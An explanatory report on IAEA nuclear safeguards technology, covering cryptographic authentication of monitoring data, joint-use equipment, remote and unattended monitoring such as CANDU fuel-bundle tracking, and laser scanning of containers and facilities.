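The inspectorate, like the host, has reason to keep some measurements confidential, because they would help a diverter. Suppose a container holds 10.00 kg of plutonium and the IAEA's instrument reads 9.92 kg because of random error. An operator who knew the true weight and saw this reading before declaring the contents could remove 80 g and declare 9.92 kg. The declaration, the reading and the contents would then agree. A hundred containers with the same error would yield 8 kg, a significant quantity. The IAEA may therefore withhold readings until the operator has made its declaration, or even until technicians have recalibrated the instrument.

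State-of-health data can be sensitive too. A host that learns a camera's backup battery has failed knows that cutting the mains will now stop the recording, so the IAEA may keep reports of such faults confidential until it has repaired them. Tolk and Zendel also recommend disguising the signal a motion sensor sends to trigger a camera, because a host that can see the signal can find out how much movement the sensor tolerates.

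### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one pixel of an image produces a very different hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. But a hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the image and calculate a new hash.

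Digital signatures solve this problem. The device signs the hash with its private key, and others can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to produce one. An alternative, the message authentication code, needs less computing power but uses the same secret key at both ends, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. Public-key signatures are better suited to equipment that the IAEA shares with a host, because the host can check the data without being able to fake them.

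Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key, but it does not prove where the data came from, since anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key. If the data must be both genuine and secret, the device has to sign and encrypt them.

Signatures can also prevent an operator from later denying that it made a declaration. Operators and national authorities send their declarations to the IAEA as signed and encrypted email attachments through a system called the safeguards mailbox. The state and the IAEA choose a certificate authority, an organisation that both trust to vouch for who owns which key.

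### A chain of signed images

Suppose a camera takes a picture every ten minutes, starting at midnight on 1 March. It stores each picture in a numbered record and signs it:

record *n* = image + time + *n* + hash of record *n* − 1

signature *n* = sign(private key, hash of record *n*)

Record 5,002, from 17:30 on 4 April, shows a cask that the operator wants to hide. The inspector checks the signatures, the counter, the times and the hashes that link the records.

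| Interference | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Somebody paints the cask out of image 5,002 | The signature does not match the record, and neither does the hash stored in record 5,003 |
| Somebody deletes record 5,002 | The counter jumps from 5,001 to 5,003, and the stored hash does not match record 5,001 |
| Somebody replaces it with record 4,858, from the same time the day before | The signature is valid, but the counter, the time and the stored hash are wrong |
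| Somebody deletes the 100 newest records | The remaining chain is perfect but ends 16 hours and 40 minutes too early |
| Somebody cuts the camera's power for 40 minutes | The counter and hashes continue normally, and only the times show a gap |
| Somebody holds a photograph of the empty hall in front of the lens | Every check succeeds |

Signed counters and times would reveal most of this without the linked hashes. The hashes matter most if somebody steals the private key. The thief could alter an old record and sign it again, but would also have to rebuild every later record. If the camera had sent one hash to Vienna each evening, the rebuilt chain would not match the hashes already sent, so the thief could change only what the camera had recorded since the last transmission without being detected.

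Recorded times are only as reliable as the clock. If the host could set the clock back after a power cut, the gap would disappear from the record. The IAEA therefore requires a trustworthy clock or a trusted time-stamping service.

The photograph passes because its signature shows which camera took it but not whether the scene is genuine. Other sensors have the same weakness. Tolk and Zendel warn that a host could place shielding or an extra radiation source near a detector, which would then sign an accurate measurement of manipulated conditions. To detect this, inspectors need physical evidence, such as footage from a second camera that watches the detector or their own measurement with a portable instrument.

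### Keys, cables and custody

Cryptography protects data only after a device has signed them. If an unprotected cable carries the raw signal from a detector to a computer that signs it, an intruder can feed a false signal into the cable and the computer will sign that instead. Either the signing has to happen beside the sensor, or the whole cable has to run through tamper-indicating conduit.

Tolk and colleagues report that one plant had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit because its designers had put the electronics far from the sensors and nobody had enclosed the cables during construction. Installers can pull a cable through only a limited length of conduit, so the route also needed sealed junction boxes, whose seals inspectors then had to check. Signing the data at the sensor would have made much of this unnecessary, because signed data can travel over ordinary cables. In at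 least one installation, signed data travelled over the host country's own network and were stored on its computers.

The component that stores the private key is security-critical, a term the IAEA glossary applies to any hardware or software component that contains confidential or sensitive information critical to the security of the equipment. If an intruder extracts the key, later signatures no longer prove that the data are authentic, however strong the algorithm. The key therefore needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, preferably one that erases it when somebody breaks in, as some electronic seals do.

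The inspectorate also has to generate keys, load them into devices, record which key belongs to which device, replace them and cancel any that may have been stolen. Sharing one key among a thousand seals would make this easier, but a single theft would compromise them all. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, warns that an adversary who could modify, insert or even read messages might undermine verification of an operator's declarations. Its conference abstract describes key management as potentially the "critical weak link" in practical information security.

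Equipment needs protection long before it is installed. A host that got hold of a camera in a warehouse could alter its software or copy its key, and the camera would then produce valid signatures for years. Tolk and colleagues say that unused equipment must stay in a sealed, tamper-indicating enclosure whenever an unauthorised person might reach it, including during shipment and decommissioning, so a locked cupboard is not enough. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues also treat security as a concern throughout the equipment's life cycle, since most safeguards devices now contain digital systems.

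The supply chain is harder to control because the inspectorate does not make its own chips. It can buy parts without revealing where it will use them, take some apart, and compare the software on a delivered device with an approved copy. But these measures would not reliably detect a well-hidden change inside a chip.

Checks after installation are also difficult. An inspector could ask a device for the hash of its software, but altered software could return the expected hash. It is safer to read the memory with the inspectorate's own tool, or to exchange a randomly chosen module and examine it in Vienna. Inspectors also have to check enclosures and conduits, sometimes from scaffolding and always with an escort from the plant. Tolk and colleagues recommend several layers of active intrusion detection, which could make most of these physical checks unnecessary unless an anomaly occurs. They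 also say every system needs a plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a possible compromise.

### Validation and authorisation

After validating a device's design and security, the IAEA must still authorise it, which means establishing that its results can effectively support verification. A validated camera could fail this test if, for example, its pictures were too coarse to distinguish two types of cask.

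Both decisions apply to a particular version of the equipment. Tolk and colleagues note that a modification may require a new vulnerability review, depending on how extensive it is. This can delay even useful changes. If a software supplier publishes a security patch, the IAEA has to choose between temporarily leaving a known flaw in place and installing code it has not fully examined.

### Sharing equipment with the host

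Modern plants contain many expensive instruments, and the operator and inspectors often want to measure the same things. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. The IAEA may share joint-use equipment with an operator or with a state or regional authority. Sharing can save money, reduce radiation exposure and give inspectors data they could not get with separate equipment.

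When inspectors and the operator share equipment, the inspectorate may end up checking the operator against the operator's own instrument. Inspectors can compare readings from two separate scales and treat a large difference as a possible sign of diversion, but with one shared scale the difference is always zero, even if its calibration is biased. An instrument is also easier to defeat when the host knows exactly how it performs.

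To limit these risks, the IAEA's head of safeguards must approve each joint-use arrangement. Reviewers must examine the system's vulnerabilities once for general authorisation and again for the way the parties will use it. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless IAEA staff are present. Only the IAEA approves and installs software updates. If the equipment falls short of the requirements, the parties must agree on additional measures to compensate.

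These rules reduce the savings. An operator that has to declare a weight before seeing the reading still needs another way to determine the weight. When a shared instrument breaks down, the operator may also have to wait for a technician from Vienna. Tolk and colleagues conclude that joint use may not be appropriate where the delay would cause the operator significant problems.

Sharing equipment is easier to justify where the operator has little reason to keep the data secret and inspectors can check the data against something else. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) examines plants that pack spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. The cranes there can weigh what they lift. Inspectors could combine weight with direction of movement to follow each fuel assembly and canister through the plant after the fuel is last measured.

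Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System makes this kind of sharing possible. It sits in the signal path as close as possible to the operator's sensor, copies the data stream exactly, then signs and encrypts the copy for the inspectorate. The original signal continues to the operator, so the plant runs as before. Finch and colleagues report a field test at Springfields in the United Kingdom. The system proves what the sensor sent, but if the crane's scale is miscalibrated, the copy will contain the same error. Inspectors could test the scale by lifting a known weight with the crane.

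The IAEA can also check its other evidence against data from operator equipment that it does not trust. This adds little if the operator fabricates both, but it makes a false account harder to maintain.

Hosts contribute equipment as well as data. In the year to June 2025, state and regional authorities provided the IAEA with surveillance cameras and related hardware for joint use, and developed software for reviewing data from the field. This saves the agency money, but it also means that some of its suppliers have a stake in its findings, so what they supply must be independently validated.

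### Cyberattacks and quantum computers

Network connections and programmable parts give an intruder more ways in. In 2016, Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory noted in *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* that the IAEA's guidance on protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattack did not specifically address safeguards equipment.

In January 2026 the IAEA listed the ability to recover from disasters such as a massive cyberattack among its 17 highest priorities for outside support. It also wanted help to detect and deal with breaches of unattended systems more quickly, including through better checks on conduits, but this was not among the top 17. The agency was particularly concerned about threats from new technology.

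The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) held a workshop with 20 experts and regulators in October 2025 on connected sensors and AI in nuclear facilities. Its report warns of more vulnerabilities and new kinds of attack on AI systems. The workshop covered the plants' own systems, but inspectors depend on those systems when they use an operator's data.

Security measures can cause problems for the host. *Encryption Effects on Short Range Communication* (Lamb and White, 2026) describes a tension between safety and security in digital plant controls, now that standards require encryption for industrial communications. A control signal delayed by a failed key could be dangerous, whereas a late surveillance image is usually only a nuisance. This is a good reason to keep the inspectorate's equipment off the plant's control circuits.

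A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use. *Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2018), from Sandia, concludes that systems with shared secret keys would need longer keys, while public-key systems would need new methods. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Releases First Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has since standardised three quantum-resistant algorithms and aims to move all high-priority systems to such methods by 2035.

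Encrypted data are already at risk, because somebody can copy them now and decrypt them once a computer exists that can break the encryption. A host that did this would learn what the inspectorate's instruments had measured years earlier, which might no longer matter much, but another state or a company might learn industrial secrets that were still valuable. The IAEA chooses key lengths according to how long the data need protection.

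Forging a signature, by contrast, requires a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so images already safely in Vienna would remain good evidence. Devices still in service when such a computer appears would be at risk, and the assumed opponent in safeguards is a state, which might well be among the first to have one. A seal installed in 2026 for ten years would still be in use after NIST's target date, so its designers should make sure that the IAEA can replace the algorithm without replacing the seal.

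The new signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve method. The extra size hardly matters for a 200,000-byte camera image. But a radio seal that sends a 50-byte status message would have to transmit more than 20 times as much data, which would drain its battery faster.

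## Unattended and remote monitoring in place of inspectors

Inspectors do not always have to visit a plant to collect data, because signed data can be sent over an ordinary network and still count as evidence. This relies on two techniques that people often treat as one. An unattended monitoring system is tamper-indicating equipment that measures or records continuously without an inspector present. Remote data transmission securely sends safeguards data from a facility to the inspectorate's offices.

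Unattended monitoring and remote transmission can each be used without the other. The IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook describes a neutron detector in a sealable box with its own electronics, memory and battery. It collects data for more than eight weeks without needing a link to Vienna, after which somebody exchanges the whole box for a recharged one. Conversely, an inspector who measures a container with a handheld instrument and uploads the reading from the plant uses remote transmission, but the measurement is attended.

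### What the equipment measures

Unattended systems can measure much that a camera cannot see. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) lists unattended detectors for neutrons and gamma rays, and sensors for temperature and flow. At a research reactor, for example, a monitor on the primary cooling loop can work out the reactor's power:

power = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

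If 100 kg of water flows through the core each second and warms by 10 °C, the power is 100 × 4.2 × 10 = 4,200 kilowatts, or 4.2 megawatts. Adding up the power over months gives the total energy, which shows whether the reactor ran as declared and whether it could have produced a substantial amount of fissile material. Operators of research reactors often rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it, so this method is useful because it doesn't depend on radiation.

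A typical system consists of sensors in the plant and a tamper-indicating cabinet that holds a data module, an industrial computer and a backup power supply. Before installation, the IAEA runs each system in Vienna on simulated signals for at least 90 days, the usual time between visits in 2011. Components prone to early failure therefore tend to fail during the test, when a technician can reach them.

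### Following a fuel bundle to the pool

Operators shut down most power reactors every year or two to refuel, so an inspector can plan to be there. CANDU reactors refuel while running, using machines that push fresh fuel bundles into one end of a horizontal channel and collect used ones at the other. A large unit discharges around 15 bundles a day on average. Each used bundle contains perhaps 70 g of plutonium, so about 115 bundles, or roughly eight days of discharges, contain a significant quantity. An inspector who wanted to see every bundle leave would have to be at the plant almost every day, and even then could not go near the reactor face.

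The IAEA instead puts instruments along the route. The core discharge monitor sits in the inaccessible area by the reactor face and continuously records neutrons and gamma rays. It detects irradiated fuel as it leaves the core, whether the reactor is running or shut down. The monitor also indicates the reactor's power, because its background signal rises as power increases.

The fuelling machine then passes the bundles towards the storage pool. On the way, the bundle counter uses several gamma detectors behind narrow openings in its shielding to count the bundles and record their direction. Bundles normally travel in pairs, so the software has to recognise two that pass together. Simpler "yes/no" monitors cover access ports outside the normal route and show whether any irradiated fuel has left that way. A camera at the pool records how the fuel is handled after it arrives.

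Suppose the operator declares that it discharged eight bundles on 12 May. The core monitor shows a discharge at 09:20. The counter registers four pairs moving towards the pool between 10:05 and 10:30, the pool camera shows fuel handling at about the same time, and the yes/no monitors show nothing. The times and the count fit the declaration, and an inspector can confirm this in minutes, weeks later and in another country. Other results would need an explanation:

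| What the instruments show | What might have happened | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| A discharge at the core, but only six bundles at the counter | Two bundles are still in the fuelling machine, or took another route | Later counts and the yes/no monitors |
| A discharge that the operator did not declare | A clerical omission, or an attempt to hide fuel | Whether the bundles reached the pool |
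| Bundles at the counter, but no discharge at the core | The core monitor failed, or the fuel had left the core earlier | State-of-health data and earlier discharges |
| Bundles moving away from the pool | Somebody is taking fuel back out | Pool images, then the fuel itself |

The counts also go into the accounts. If the pool held 40,000 bundles at the start of a quarter, 1,350 arrived and none left, it should hold 41,350 at the end. Inspectors still have to check that total against the pool from time to time, because the counter covers only a passage, not the pool itself.

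Matching depends on accurate clocks. If the counter's clock were an hour slow, the bundles would seem to pass it before they had left the core. The core monitor, counter and yes/no monitors belong to one equipment family and use the same type of data module, so a design fault could affect all three, though not the camera. None of these instruments measures how much plutonium a bundle contains.

The approach is still spreading at the plants it seems to suit best. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that it was strengthening the technical measures at Canada's operating CANDU reactors and their dry stores. In the previous year it had finished installing cameras at one site and settled the equipment specifications for one of three dry storage facilities. It was still discussing equipment, costs and funding for the others.

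### From the sensor to the inspector

Without a link, the record of the bundle's journey stays in the plant until someone collects it. With one, the data follow this path:

1. The sensor or camera produces a reading or an image, and a module beside it signs the data.
2. The equipment stores the data locally.
3. An encrypted connection carries the data to Vienna or a regional office.
4. Software at the receiving end checks that the data are authentic and complete.
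5. An inspector reviews the results and compares them with the operator's declarations.

The connection may use a satellite, a mobile network or an ordinary internet line. Some plants let the IAEA send data through an encrypted channel on the plant's own network. The agency now collects data directly from cameras and radiation sensors wherever it can, which leaves fewer intermediate computers to break down.

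In 2007 the IAEA set up a data centre in Vienna to receive the transmissions. Its software checks for missing or black images and for radiation readings beyond a set threshold. A newer review program, developed with the European Commission, combines different kinds of data. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised its use at more than 20 additional facilities. The two organisations are also developing a near-real-time version for a few sites, so that inspectors can learn of a problem before a canister is permanently closed.

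The centre also collects state-of-health data every night, and technicians can often correct a fault from Vienna. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a camera fails at a random moment, it will be out of action for 45 days on average before anyone notices. If the nightly check reveals the fault and a technician needs ten days to get there, the camera will be out of action for about 11 days. With some faults, such as a weakening battery, the technician may arrive before the camera stops working.

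When a link drops, the equipment can send its stored data later, but until then the IAEA loses its nightly assurance that the equipment still works. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, transmission stopped on 30 May 2022 and resumed almost two weeks later, according to Modern Power Systems. A two-week gap is tolerable for spent fuel, which has a three-month timeliness goal, but would use up about half the month allowed for highly enriched uranium. Staff in Vienna cannot always tell whether the cause is a failed router or a dismantled camera, and may have to wait until the connection returns or an inspector arrives to find out.

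### Growth since 1997

The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997. It had six connected systems in 1999, 86 in 2004 and 233 in 2010. The 2010 total consisted of 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitors. The agency thought at the time that the total might double within five years.

Later figures use different units, so it is hard to say whether this happened. By 2022 the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states, but one system can produce several streams. An undated American Nuclear Society fact sheet, published no later than 2021, gives 137 remotely monitored facilities, and the IAEA reported 165 for 2023, about one in eight of the places under safeguards. Besides its cameras, the IAEA counts 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide, but inspectors still collect the data from some of these by hand.

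Remote monitoring has continued to expand since 2023. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved remote transmission for routine use at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Ukraine's central store for spent fuel already relies on unattended equipment with remote links, and so will a large plant being built in Japan to make fuel containing plutonium. The IAEA's resource priorities, which list its needs for outside support, include a heading for expanding remote monitoring.

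### How many inspection days it saves

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, an average of 1.2 for each of the 233 systems connected that year. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours. The saving was modest, about 2 per cent of the 13,000 days the agency spent in the field in 2014, though the two measures are not quite the same. The estimate leaves out travel, which can take longer than the inspection.

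The IAEA warned in 2011 that actual savings were hard to quantify, because remote monitoring had become part of many safeguards approaches and could not be judged in isolation. Measuring a saving requires knowing how many days inspectors would have spent without remote monitoring. A plant like the one in Japan, where the whole approach assumes remote data from the start, has no earlier period for comparison.

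Other changes have reduced inspections at the same time. When the IAEA has drawn its broader conclusion for a state, it can relax the detection goal for spent fuel at power reactors from three months to a year. If a reactor went from four inspections a year to one in the same period that the agency connected its cameras to Vienna, the broader conclusion could account for all of the reduction. The agency recognised this problem and said that remote monitoring might not be worth the money at light-water reactors in countries with an additional protocol. It required a cost–benefit analysis before every new installation.

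Inspectors' field work has increased along with remote monitoring. Between the American Nuclear Society's fact sheet and the 2023 figures, the number of remotely monitored facilities rose by 20 per cent, days in the field rose from 13,612 to 14,302, and field verifications rose from 3,011 to 3,136. The amount of material under safeguards was also growing, so without remote monitoring the agency might have needed even more days in the field. Inspectors may also have used the time they saved for other work at the same plants. Either way, remote monitoring seems to have slowed the growth of field work more than it has reduced the total.

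### What still needs a person

Remote data are best at showing whether something moved, when, and past which point. They can also replace some of inspectors' on-site work, such as taking inventory of the IAEA's connected equipment, which the agency now does remotely.

Some measurements can be made without an inspector present. At one type of station for plutonium canisters, the inspector chooses which canisters to measure and gives the operator an electronic list, and the plant's staff bring them to the instrument during their normal shifts. Neutrons from each canister trigger a camera that records the canister's identity, and the inspector collects the results at the end of the campaign.

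Other tasks are much harder to do remotely. Someone has to be on site to take samples, examine the walls of a container, check a passive seal and confirm that the building matches its declared design. Inspectors also have to verify inventories on site if no instrument covers the individual items. When the Zaporizhzhia link came back, the agency's director general welcomed it but said that inspectors still had to go there as soon as possible for essential verification that they could not do remotely. A robot that the IAEA has authorised for checking spent fuel under water reduces the time people spend beside the pool, but staff still have to bring it there and deploy it.

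Inspectors are also needed when the data are odd. If a bundle count is unexplained, an inspector may have to go to the pool and measure the fuel. With remote monitoring, the inspector can go sooner and will know where to look.

### Adding unannounced inspections

An inspector who arrives without warning can check whether remote monitoring data match what is happening at the facility. INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, allows the IAEA to carry out part of its routine inspections without advance notice, on the principle of random sampling. The operator must submit its declaration before it knows whether an inspector will check it.

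Random visits alone have a limited chance of catching a diversion that the operator can quickly conceal. If the evidence remains visible for *d* days and inspectors make *k* visits a year on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one falls in that period is

1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*k*

If inspectors make four randomly timed visits a year and evidence of a diversion lasts 30 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is 29 per cent. If the evidence lasts 90 days, the chance rises to 68 per cent. Cameras and counters can make the evidence last longer, because an operator who wants to hide missing fuel with a dummy or with fuel borrowed from elsewhere must do so without the equipment recording it. An inspector in the hall can also see whether a camera is filming the real scene or a photograph of it, which the equipment may not detect.

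Surprise inspections are difficult in practice because inspectors may need visas, flights and an escort at the gate, each of which gives the host some warning. The IAEA has regional offices in Canada and Japan, which help where they are close to the plants. It regards better randomisation, along with advanced technology, as key to effective and efficient safeguards.

### When travel stopped

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether remote monitoring could replace inspectors. Border closures and cancelled flights gave the IAEA a strong incentive to rely on remote data wherever they were good enough. These data proved critical for maintaining continuity of knowledge, but the agency also kept sending inspectors. Some drove across Europe, and the agency sometimes chartered aircraft. In 2021, quarantine added 2,136 calendar days to inspectors' time in the field, equal to more than 14 per cent of all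 field days that year.

The IAEA would hardly have made this effort if it could have done the same work from Vienna. It had to travel partly because of its legal duty to inspect and partly because of its equipment. A detector with eight weeks of battery life needs a visit every eight weeks, even during a pandemic. Systems with outside power and a working data link could go longer between visits, but a technician would still have had to travel to fix a hardware fault.

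### Objections from host states

Besides encrypting data, designers can protect a state's commercial secrets by limiting what a device reports. The IAEA has used a monitor of this kind at gas centrifuge plants. It measures the gamma rays from uranium-235 in a product pipe and corrects for gas pressure, but gives the inspectorate only a "go/no go" answer on whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium. It also reports twice a day on whether it is working properly, and raises an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low enriched. The inspectorate therefore learns less about the plant and has less data to examine if it doubts the answer.

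The IAEA says the connection itself is cheap, with monthly charges similar to those for a household internet line. Fewer and shorter visits also mean that operators spend less time escorting inspectors. The hardware is expensive. In June 2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 registered items, including laboratory and computer equipment, which had cost more than €259 million in total. It expected replacements from the late 2020s to cost more than past contributions had provided. Saving inspection days now may therefore lead to higher equipment bills later, which someone must agree to pay, as Canada's unfinished discussions show.

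The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer with technology. A government that accepted periodic inspections may dislike a foreign organisation receiving data from its plants every day. Unattended equipment records the same data anyway, so transmission mostly just changes when the inspectorate gets them, but the timing can matter. The IAEA has a monitor for rail shipments of spent fuel that combines radiation detectors, cameras and satellite positioning. The train's live position would be useful to anyone planning to attack it, so the parties could agree to delay transmission until the shipment has arrived.

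A state may also ask for a copy of the data. The IAEA does not usually give individual states detailed information from its equipment, but its head of safeguards can approve exceptions. Under an automated arrangement introduced in 2009, the operator or national authority first submits an encrypted declaration. The agency releases the relevant data only after the system has checked the declaration, so the state cannot adjust it to match what the instruments recorded.

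## Laser mapping and 3D scanning of containers and buildings

Unlike cameras and bundle counters, which record movement, laser scanners measure the shape of a container or the layout of a room. Inspectors can use them to check whether a container is the same one as before, whether somebody has cut into its surface and repaired it, and whether the operator has altered the building. All three checks require an earlier scan for comparison, but the detail needed differs greatly. An undeclared pipe may be several centimetres thick, whereas a good repair may differ from the original surface by less than a millimetre. Laser curtains use similar equipment to monitor a space continuously for moving objects.

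### From laser pulse to point cloud

A scanner for rooms typically sends out a pulse of light and times its return:

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling there and back. A pulse reflected from a wall 10 m away returns after about 67 billionths of a second. Measuring the distance to within 3 cm requires a timer accurate to 0.2 billionths of a second. Fine surface detail requires other methods. For containers, the IAEA has used interferometry, which works out distance from the way light waves combine.

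The scanner also records the direction of each pulse. The distance and direction give the position of one point on a surface, and the scanner rotates its head or a mirror to collect millions of these points, called a point cloud. The laser reaches only surfaces in its line of sight, so inspectors usually have to scan a room from several positions and combine the results.

To compare two scans, software first has to align them. A common method pairs each point *p* in the new scan with the nearest point *q* in the old one, and then looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimise the sum of

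|*Rp* + *t* − *q*|²

over all pairs. It then pairs the points again and repeats the calculation until the fit stops improving. The scanner therefore does not have to stand where it stood the first time, and according to Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, it can even be a different model. But alignment can also conceal a change. If an operator moved every tank in a room 10 cm to the left and the scans covered only the tanks, the software would treat the move as a difference in scanner position. Scanning the walls as well prevents this.

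### Telling a change from an error

SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, washed the walls and roof of a tunnel and then scanned it with a point accuracy better than 5 mm. Geo Week News' *3D Scanning Nuclear Power Plants* gives a similar figure of 2 to 6 mm for working plants.

Suppose inspectors scan a room twice, with a random error of 5 mm (one standard deviation) at each point, and that alignment adds an error of 3 mm shared by all points. The error in the difference between the scans at one point is then

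√(5² + 5² + 3²) = 7.7 mm

If the software flags only differences of more than three times this error, the threshold is 23 mm. A pipe that has moved 30 mm will be flagged, but one that has moved 10 mm will not. The software can do better by averaging neighbouring points on the pipe. With 100 points, the random part of the error falls from 7.1 to 0.7 mm, provided the errors are independent, but the alignment error remains:

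√(0.7² + 3²) = 3.1 mm

The threshold is now about 9 mm, low enough to detect the 10 mm displacement. Averaging more points would hardly lower it further, because the alignment error accounts for almost all of it.

Averaging also reduces false alarms. In a cloud of ten million points, about 27,000 would exceed a three-standard-deviation threshold by chance. A single deviating point is therefore weak evidence of a change, but a hundred of them in the shape of a pipe would justify an inspection visit.

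### Recognising a cylinder by its surface

Enrichment plants receive and ship uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders that look much alike. A full 48-inch cylinder of natural uranium contains roughly 60 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors want to confirm that each cylinder entering the process is on their list.

UF6 cylinders are usually identified by a nameplate. The World Nuclear Transport Institute's *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) notes that transport standards require a metal plate with the owner, serial number and certifications, but that the industry has no standard format for the number. It proposes a global identifier, mainly for cylinders 30 or 48 inches across. This should reduce clerical confusion, but somebody could still move a plate to another cylinder or copy it.

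The laser item identification system identifies each UF6 cylinder by irregularities in its surface, which the IAEA says remain intact even in extreme conditions. An inspector with a portable unit scans the cylinders that the plant intends to use over the coming months. A fixed unit then scans each cylinder as it passes between process areas and checks for a match, without an inspector present. Ruggeri, Boström and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic laser-based identification for UF6 cylinders*, evaluated the system on data from several years, including a full year of field tests at a working facility. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* describes a practical difficulty in placing the fixed unit, which needs a location where it can handle every type of cylinder and also detect non-standard containers.

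A match is weaker evidence when the software searches a longer list. Suppose that two unrelated cylinders match by chance once in 100,000 comparisons. If the software compares an unknown cylinder with 1,000 stored ones, the chance of a false match is about 1 per cent. If the operator has to declare in advance which cylinder is coming, the software can compare the arriving cylinder with only the declared one, and the chance falls to one in 100,000.

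In 2011 the IAEA described the system as implemented but also listed it among new technologies not yet available for routine use, so it was probably still in limited use. In January 2026 the IAEA included better safeguards for enrichment plants among its highest priorities for outside support, but did not prescribe a technique.

### Looking for cuts and repaired welds

Confirming a cylinder's identity does not show whether someone has cut a hole in it and welded it shut. To find such repairs, the Joint Research Centre developed a second system, which the IAEA calls laser mapping for containment verification. *Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology* describes its use on flasks that carry mixed uranium-plutonium oxide fuel. The system maps the whole surface at low resolution and the weld seams at higher resolution. The developers assume that anyone who cuts a flask open and restores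 it will alter either the exact shape of the surface or the ripples that form when molten weld metal solidifies.

Inspectors make the reference map when the flask is manufactured or sealed, and later rescan random parts of the flask. If they rescan a fifth of the surface at each visit, they have a 20 per cent chance of covering one small repair in a single visit and a 67 per cent chance over five visits. The welds are short enough to scan completely every time, which seems worthwhile because a weld is an obvious place to cut.

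Refalo, of the Westinghouse Savannah River Company, reports that American engineers first planned to examine closure welds at one facility with digital radiography and computed tomography. The plan needed two systems, the equipment itself had to be tamper-indicating, and the approach was too expensive. The engineers instead proposed laser mapping to the IAEA, using a laser displacement sensor, and initial tests with container-handling equipment were promising.

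By 2011 the IAEA had implemented laser mapping for containers. The method measures only shape, so a coarse map might not show a hole that had been plugged and ground smooth, like those Tolk and Stoker found with their eddy-current scanner.

### Comparing a building with its earlier scan

Design information verification used to depend mainly on inspectors walking through a plant with blueprints and simple hand-held instruments. In a reprocessing plant with many kilometres of pipework, an inspector could easily overlook one extra pipe that lets plutonium solution bypass a measuring point.

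The Joint Research Centre built the first prototype of its 3D laser range finder in 2002, and the IAEA later used the system at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. Jung and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Inspectors scan the area from several positions and build a reference model, as complete and accurate as possible.
2. They compare it with the operator's drawings or computer model.
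3. At a later visit they scan the area again, and the software calculates how far each surface has moved.
4. The inspector sets a minimum displacement, and the software marks everything above it in colour and logs its coordinates.
5. The inspector investigates each marked change.

A scan takes a few minutes and is accurate to millimetres. The IAEA also tested the system for verifying reactor containments and for detecting changes in large storage areas. *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* discusses stores of natural, depleted and reprocessed uranium, where containers seldom move. Inspectors there could concentrate on the few places that differ from the previous scan. The IAEA now lists a laser-based system among the tools for comparing a site with declared activities.

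The longest published record comes from Onkalo, the underground repository for spent fuel in Finland. Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues report in *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (2025) that inspectors have scanned the site since 2014. After each tunnel section is excavated, they scan it with a high-precision instrument on a fixed stand and add the result to a 3D model of the site. For later checks they use a faster mobile scanner. The repository's owner was still waiting for an operating licence in August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), so inspectors had more than ten years to document the tunnels before the repository could begin operating.

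### Scanning on the move

An inspector carries the mobile scanner on their back and scans while walking, which saves them from setting up a tripod every few metres at a site with several kilometres of tunnel. Euronews' *Nuclear inspection 3D scanner for easier checks at underground site* (2018) reports that the scanner produces a map in real time, determines its position without a satellite signal, and immediately shows differences from the reference model.

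The mobile scanner estimates its position by matching each new view with the previous ones, so small errors accumulate. A drift of 0.1 per cent would be 50 cm after a 500 m walk. The error is hard to notice because the nearby surroundings still look right, but comparison with an accurate scan would show walls that appear to have moved. Continuously matching the mobile scan against the fixed-stand model corrects the drift, which is a good reason to use the slower fixed-stand scanner for the reference.

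A robot could carry the scanner through areas with high radiation and follow the same route each time. In January 2026 the IAEA listed wider use of robots for verification among the capabilities it wanted support for, but not among its 17 highest priorities. Engineers who plan the dismantling of nuclear plants are also working on combining robots with automatic scan comparison, but in 2026 they had not yet completed their demonstrations. A robot kept at the plant would need protection against tampering, like any other unattended equipment, which is unnecessary if an inspector brings the scanner and takes it away afterward.

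### Laser curtains

A laser curtain is fixed in place and scans continuously. Richter traces the idea to IAEA work between 1977 and 1986 on a laser that swept just above the water of a spent fuel pool to detect anything being lifted out.

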